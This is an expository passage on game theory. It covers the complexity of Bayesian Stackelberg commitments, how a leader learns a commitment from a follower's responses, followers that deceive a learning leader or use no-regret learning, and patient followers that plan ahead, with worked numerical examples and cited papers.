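Bayesian games are much harder to solve than games with one type, because the leader must choose which response to induce from every type at once. Ten types with ten actions each give ten billion combinations of responses, and each combination needs its own linear program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard.

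The leader's best commitment is hard even to approximate. If there are K types and the leader's payoffs are never negative, the leader can always earn at least 1/K of the best possible average payoff by computing the best commitment against each type alone and keeping the most valuable one. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that guaranteeing a fraction 1/K^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any constant ε > 0, so no fast method can do much better unless P = NP.

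The worst cases need many leader actions as well as many types. When the leader has few actions, most combinations of the types' responses cannot occur. In the inspection game, each type has a single threshold, so ten types divide the inspection rates into at most 11 intervals, each with one combination of complying and cheating, although 1,024 combinations are conceivable.

### Learning a commitment from responses

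A leader that repeatedly meets the same kind of follower can find the best commitment by trial. If, for example, it does not know that undetected cheating gains the follower 2, it can halve the range of possible thresholds in each round.

| Round | Inspection probability | Follower's response | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Comply | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Comply | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | Cheat | 9.5 |
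| 4 | 0.1875 | Comply | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.156 | Cheat | 9.38 |
| 6 | 0.172 | Cheat | 9.31 |
| 7 | 0.180 | Cheat | 9.28 |

The leader now knows that the threshold lies between 0.180 and 0.1875, and can settle on 0.1875. The last five rounds cost about 36 more than staying at 0.25 would have, and committing to 0.1875 saves only 0.0625 per round, so the leader needs more than 580 further rounds to recover the extra cost of the search.

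With more actions, the leader has to find whole boundaries between best-response regions. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, gave a method for doing this:

1. The leader tries random commitments until it has seen every response whose region is not too small.
2. It picks a commitment that could still belong to either of two regions and observes the response.
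3. It searches along the line from that commitment to a known point of another region, halving the distance each time, until it reaches a boundary.
4. It tries commitments close to that boundary point to work out the direction of the boundary.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the possible regions no longer overlap, then solves the usual linear programs.

If the leader has d actions, the follower has k, and each payoff is specified with L bits, the search for boundaries takes on the order of dk²L rounds. The random search in the first step can take longer. If the smallest relevant region fills a fraction ε of all commitments, the leader needs on the order of (k log k)/ε rounds to find it.

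Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, point out that a region can be so small that this is no better than trying everything, even if the leader has only two actions. Their method keeps two estimates of each region, an inner one of commitments known to be in the region and an outer one of all commitments not yet ruled out. The leader tries the corners of the outer estimate. If every corner produces the same response, the whole estimate belongs to that response's region, because a region contains all mixtures of its points. If a corner produces a different response, the leader has found another point in that response's region, and perhaps a response it had not seen before.

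This takes few rounds when either player has few actions. When each player has ten actions, the bound on the number of corners is about 1.8 million. Peng and colleagues prove that in some games, the number of rounds every method needs grows exponentially with the number of leader actions.

Learning is harder still when the follower has several unknown types. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (February 2026) studies a leader that initially knows neither the types' payoffs nor their probabilities and faces a newly drawn type each round. It measures the leader's regret, which is its total cost over T rounds minus the total cost it would have had under the best fixed commitment.

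The paper proves that a leader that sees only responses may learn almost nothing. In some games with a handful of actions and types, one tiny region of commitments makes every type choose the only response that benefits the leader. Every commitment outside the region produces the same feedback, so the leader cannot tell where the region is. The inspector, by contrast, learns from each response whether to raise or lower the rate. In the worst of these games, any method has regret of the order of 2^(2L), where L is the number of bits in each payoff, or about 2^64 for 32-bit payoffs.

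If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, regret grows only like √T when the number of leader actions is fixed, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm works in stages, doubling its precision each time. In each stage, it estimates how common each type is, maps the regions of types that are common enough to matter, and discards commitments that are clearly too costly. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, even if it knows every type's payoffs. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies the same kind of learning with several followers.

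### Followers that pretend to have other costs

These learning methods rely on honest responses. Letchford and colleagues assume that a new follower arrives each round, or that the follower ignores the future. A follower that expects its responses to affect the leader's later choices may do better by responding as if its costs were different.

Suppose the leader in the duopoly tries several outputs to learn how the follower responds, and the follower acts as if its unit cost were 8 lower than it is. The follower then responds to x with (32 − x)/2 units instead of (24 − x)/2, so the leader expects a profit of x(16 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 8.

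| Follower's behaviour | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| As if its unit cost were 8 lower | 8 | 12 | 32 | 48 |

The follower's true best response to 8 units is also 8, which would earn it 64. Keeping up the pretence earns it 16 less each round, but still 12 more than an honest follower would earn. The follower has in effect taken over the leader's role by sticking to a response rule that the leader takes as given.

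Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for deceiving the leader, whether the leader learns from the follower's responses or learns the follower's payoffs directly.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a follower that can deceive the leader only by imitating another type that the leader considers possible. In its example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on the price of wildlife products. The table gives the ranger's cost, then type A's, then type B's.

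| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranger patrols area 1** | −1, 1, 1 | 1, −1/3, −1 |
| **Ranger patrols area 2** | 1, −3, −1 | −0.99, 1, 1 |

Against a known type A, the ranger patrols area 1 with probability 3/4. Both areas then cost the poacher 0 on average, and if it attacks area 1, the ranger's cost is −1/2. Against a known type B, the ranger patrols each area half the time, and its cost is 0 if the poacher attacks area 1. (The ranger can break either tie at almost no cost by patrolling area 1 slightly less.)

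If the ranger tries to learn the type from the poacher's responses, type A can gain by imitating type B. The ranger then responds by patrolling each area half the time, and type A's expected cost from attacking area 1 is (1 − 3)/2 = −1 instead of 0. Type B gains nothing by imitating type A. The ranger therefore always sees type B's behaviour, and the ranger's cost is 0 with both types.

The ranger can stop this by committing to a menu, a separate strategy for each type the poacher appears to be. It keeps the 3/4 patrol for type A. For type B, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that type B prefers area 2. The ranger's cost against type B is then 0.005 instead of 0. A type A poacher that imitates type B must now attack area 2, where its cost is (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, so it prefers to be honest. The ranger's average cost is −0.2475, compared with 0 for the best single commitment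 against both types.

The menu works only if a poacher that imitates another type keeps doing so to the end. A type A poacher that imitated type B while the ranger was learning and then attacked area 1 would still have a cost of about −1.

A follower's deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the follower pretends to prefer cooperating when the leader cooperates, the leader has a reason to commit to cooperation. In Gan and colleagues' version, each player then has a cost of 1 instead of 2, provided the follower keeps up the pretence.

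Finding the best menu, or even one close to it, is hard in general unless P = NP. The problem becomes easy if the leader can draw each type's strategy at random and uses only menus that give every follower a reason to report its type honestly.

### Followers that learn

So far, the follower has known its own costs and the leader's commitment. In repeated play, it may know neither and choose its actions based on past rounds. Its regret after T rounds is its total cost minus the total cost it would have had by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret rule makes the follower's average regret per round shrink to zero as T grows, whatever the leader does.

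Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that if a no-regret follower has no weakly dominated action, the leader can bring its average cost arbitrarily close to the optimistic Stackelberg value, given enough rounds. The leader plays the same randomised commitment every round, slightly adjusted so that the response it wants is strictly best for the follower. Every other response then adds at least a fixed amount to the follower's regret, so the follower can choose those responses only in a shrinking share of rounds.

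The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the adjustment. In the inspection game, the follower's cost is 0.1 higher for cheating than for complying if the leader inspects with probability 0.11, and 1 higher if the leader inspects with probability 0.2. Suppose the follower's regret after T rounds is at most √T.

| Rounds | Highest possible regret | Leader's highest average cost at 0.11 | Leader's highest average cost at 0.2 |
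|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.56 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.06 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The smaller margin becomes the safer choice only after about a million rounds. Deng and colleagues' result concerns the long run, so a leader that expects only a few hundred rounds should leave the follower a much clearer preference.

Deng and colleagues also identify cases in which the leader cannot do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run. These include games in which the players' costs always add up to the same number and games in which the follower has only two actions, such as the inspection game. Suppose the inspector inspects in every round of the first tenth of the game and never again, and the follower always picks the action with the better record. After the inspections, cheating has a much worse record than complying.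 Its record improves by 1 in each later round but catches up only at the end. The follower therefore complies throughout, and the leader's average cost is 0.1, which is no lower than the Stackelberg value.

With three follower actions, the leader can sometimes do better. The following game is based on one of Deng and colleagues' examples.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, −0.1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
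| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 2, −1 | −2, 0 |

The leader would like row 2 with column 3. But if it commits to row 2 more than half the time, the follower chooses column 2, and if it commits to row 2 half the time or less, no column gives the leader a cost below 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose instead that the leader plays row 1 for 500 rounds and then row 2 for 500 rounds, and the follower always picks the column with the lowest total cost so far. The table shows those totals.

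| After round | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −50 | 500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 0 | 0 |

The follower plays column 1 until about round 550 and column 3 from then on. The leader's cost is 0 in the early rounds and −2 in the last 450, an average of −0.9. Column 2 would have been best for the follower throughout the second half, but the follower never plays it because of its poor results in the first half.

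The follower ends with no regret, since its total cost is 0 and no single column would have cost it less. But it would have saved 450 by playing column 2 in every round when it played column 3. The stronger no-swap-regret condition rules out such savings, because it compares each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the follower took that action. Against a follower that meets this condition, the leader cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. Over the rounds in which the follower took a given action, that action is nearly a best response to the leader's average play, as if the leader had committed to that average. The leader's average cost over those rounds therefore cannot be much below the Stackelberg value.

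The leader's advantage holds against mean-based followers, which rarely take an action whose record is clearly worse than another's. Many standard learning rules have this property. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) finds a similar weakness in followers that use UCB, a rule that sees only the cost of the action taken and tries uncertain actions more often. The leader makes one action look attractive, then changes its own play to exploit the follower's optimism about that action. The paper's proof that this beats the Stackelberg value covers only a specific class of games.

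Planning the best sequence of moves is far harder than finding the best commitment. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (October 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method always comes within a certain fixed cost per round of the best sequence, even when the leader knows the follower's costs and learning rule. The result holds for any fixed mean-based rule that reacts quickly enough to differences in the record. Zero-sum games are an exception, because a leader that best responds in each round to the follower's current probabilities has a total cost within the follower's regret of the optimum.

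A leader that does not know the follower's costs also has to learn them. A mean-based follower responds to the whole history instead of the latest commitment, so testing a new commitment can take many rounds. In some games, a leader can learn its Stackelberg strategy reasonably quickly from a no-swap-regret follower, but needs exponentially many rounds with a mean-based one. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) gives a method for finding a commitment that is approximately the best among similar ones, in which the leader changes its play a little at a time. The method is fast for a fixed accuracy, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the accuracy required.

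With two or more learning followers, the leader cannot get even the Stackelberg value in some games. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two followers. When followers learn from the same history, their choices can become coordinated in ways that a Nash equilibrium between them does not allow. The leader can still secure the value it would get if its followers responded with a correlated equilibrium.

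### Followers that plan ahead

A patient follower can also mislead a leader without a fixed plan of imitation, by accepting a higher cost now to get a better commitment later. In the original inspection game, the follower complies at inspection rates above 1/10. Suppose the inspector searches for this threshold by halving, as before. A follower that complies in all seven rounds forgoes a total gain of about 2.8 from cheating in the rounds with rates below 1/10. The inspector then settles on a rate of about 0.008. In each later round, the follower gains about 0.92 by cheating, and the inspector's cost is about 9.97.

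Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, remove most of the incentive by slowing the leader down. They assume that the follower multiplies costs one round ahead by a discount factor γ below 1, costs two rounds ahead by γ², and so on. The factor can stand for impatience, or for the chance that the follower will still be there in the next round. If the leader waits D rounds before using any response, and the follower's costs lie between 0 and 1, misleading the leader can gain the follower at most

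γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

The follower will not give up more than this amount in the present round, so its response is within this amount of optimal, and the leader can use a learning method that allows for small errors. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds reduces the amount to about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, reaching 0.05 takes a delay of about 760 rounds. If the follower doesn't discount the future at all, delay does not help.

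In security games with n targets, the leader's regret with this approach is on the order of n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)). Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of responses the leader needs to see from about n³ to about n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a follower that is as patient as the leader. The leader commits at the start to a rule that sets its strategy in each round according to the follower's earlier responses. A known result about pricing suggests that adapting in this way should not help the leader. If a seller repeatedly offers an item to a buyer with a fixed private value, no such rule earns more on average than charging the best single-round price every time. For example, a seller that starts at 96 and drops to 35 after a refusal gives a buyer who values the item at 96 a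 reason to refuse.

Albert and colleagues show that pricing is a special case. In one of their examples, the game has two rounds and the follower is equally likely to be type P or type Q. Each cell lists the leader's cost, then type P's, then type Q's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −5, −5, −5 | −2, −2, −7 |
| **Row 2** | −5, −4, −4 | −7, −2, −3 |

The best fixed commitment is to play row 1 with probability 1/3, which gives the leader an average cost of −5⅙ per round if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The better rule is to play row 2 in the first round, play it again if the follower chooses column 1, and pick a row by coin toss if the follower chooses column 2.

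Type P chooses column 1 both times. Type Q's best immediate response to row 2 is also column 1, at a cost of −4. Choosing column 2 gives it a cost of −3 now but leads to the coin toss, where column 2 gives it −5. Both plans total −8, so a slight change to the coin makes column 2 strictly better. The leader's average cost falls to −5⅜ per round. A leader that knew the follower's type but committed separately in each round would get a cost of only −5⅙, because it could not reward type Q later for choosing column 2 now.

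Albert and colleagues prove that, in randomly generated games where the leader has no action that is always best, the probability that learning helps approaches one as the number of follower types grows, if the game has enough rounds. This result depends on measuring the leader's average cost over the types. They cite work by Santiago Balseiro and others in which the leader instead prepares for the worst case over possible distributions. In that setting, under two assumptions that Albert and colleagues' games also satisfy, repeating the best single-round strategy is optimal. The results also rely on the leader committing to the whole rule. If the leader can revise its plans, a follower that reveals how much it can do may face a more demanding target in the next round, so it holds back from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

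Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much a given amount of manipulation can harm the leader. Their leader estimates a single unknown number in the follower's costs from noisy observations of its actions. As in the duopoly, deviating from its best response raises the follower's cost in proportion to the square of the deviation, and the follower will accept a total increase of at most C over T rounds. The leader's lowest achievable regret is of order log T if C is smaller than that, and of order C if C is larger, up to a limit proportional to T. If C is fixed, the harm to the leader per round therefore shrinks as the game goes on, but a follower that accepts a constant increase every round can keep the leader from ever learning its costs accurately.

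Manipulation can also reduce the leader's regret. In one example, the leader's learning rule is biased, and a follower with a small budget moves the leader's estimate back towards the true value. With a larger budget, the follower moves it too far, and the leader's regret rises again.
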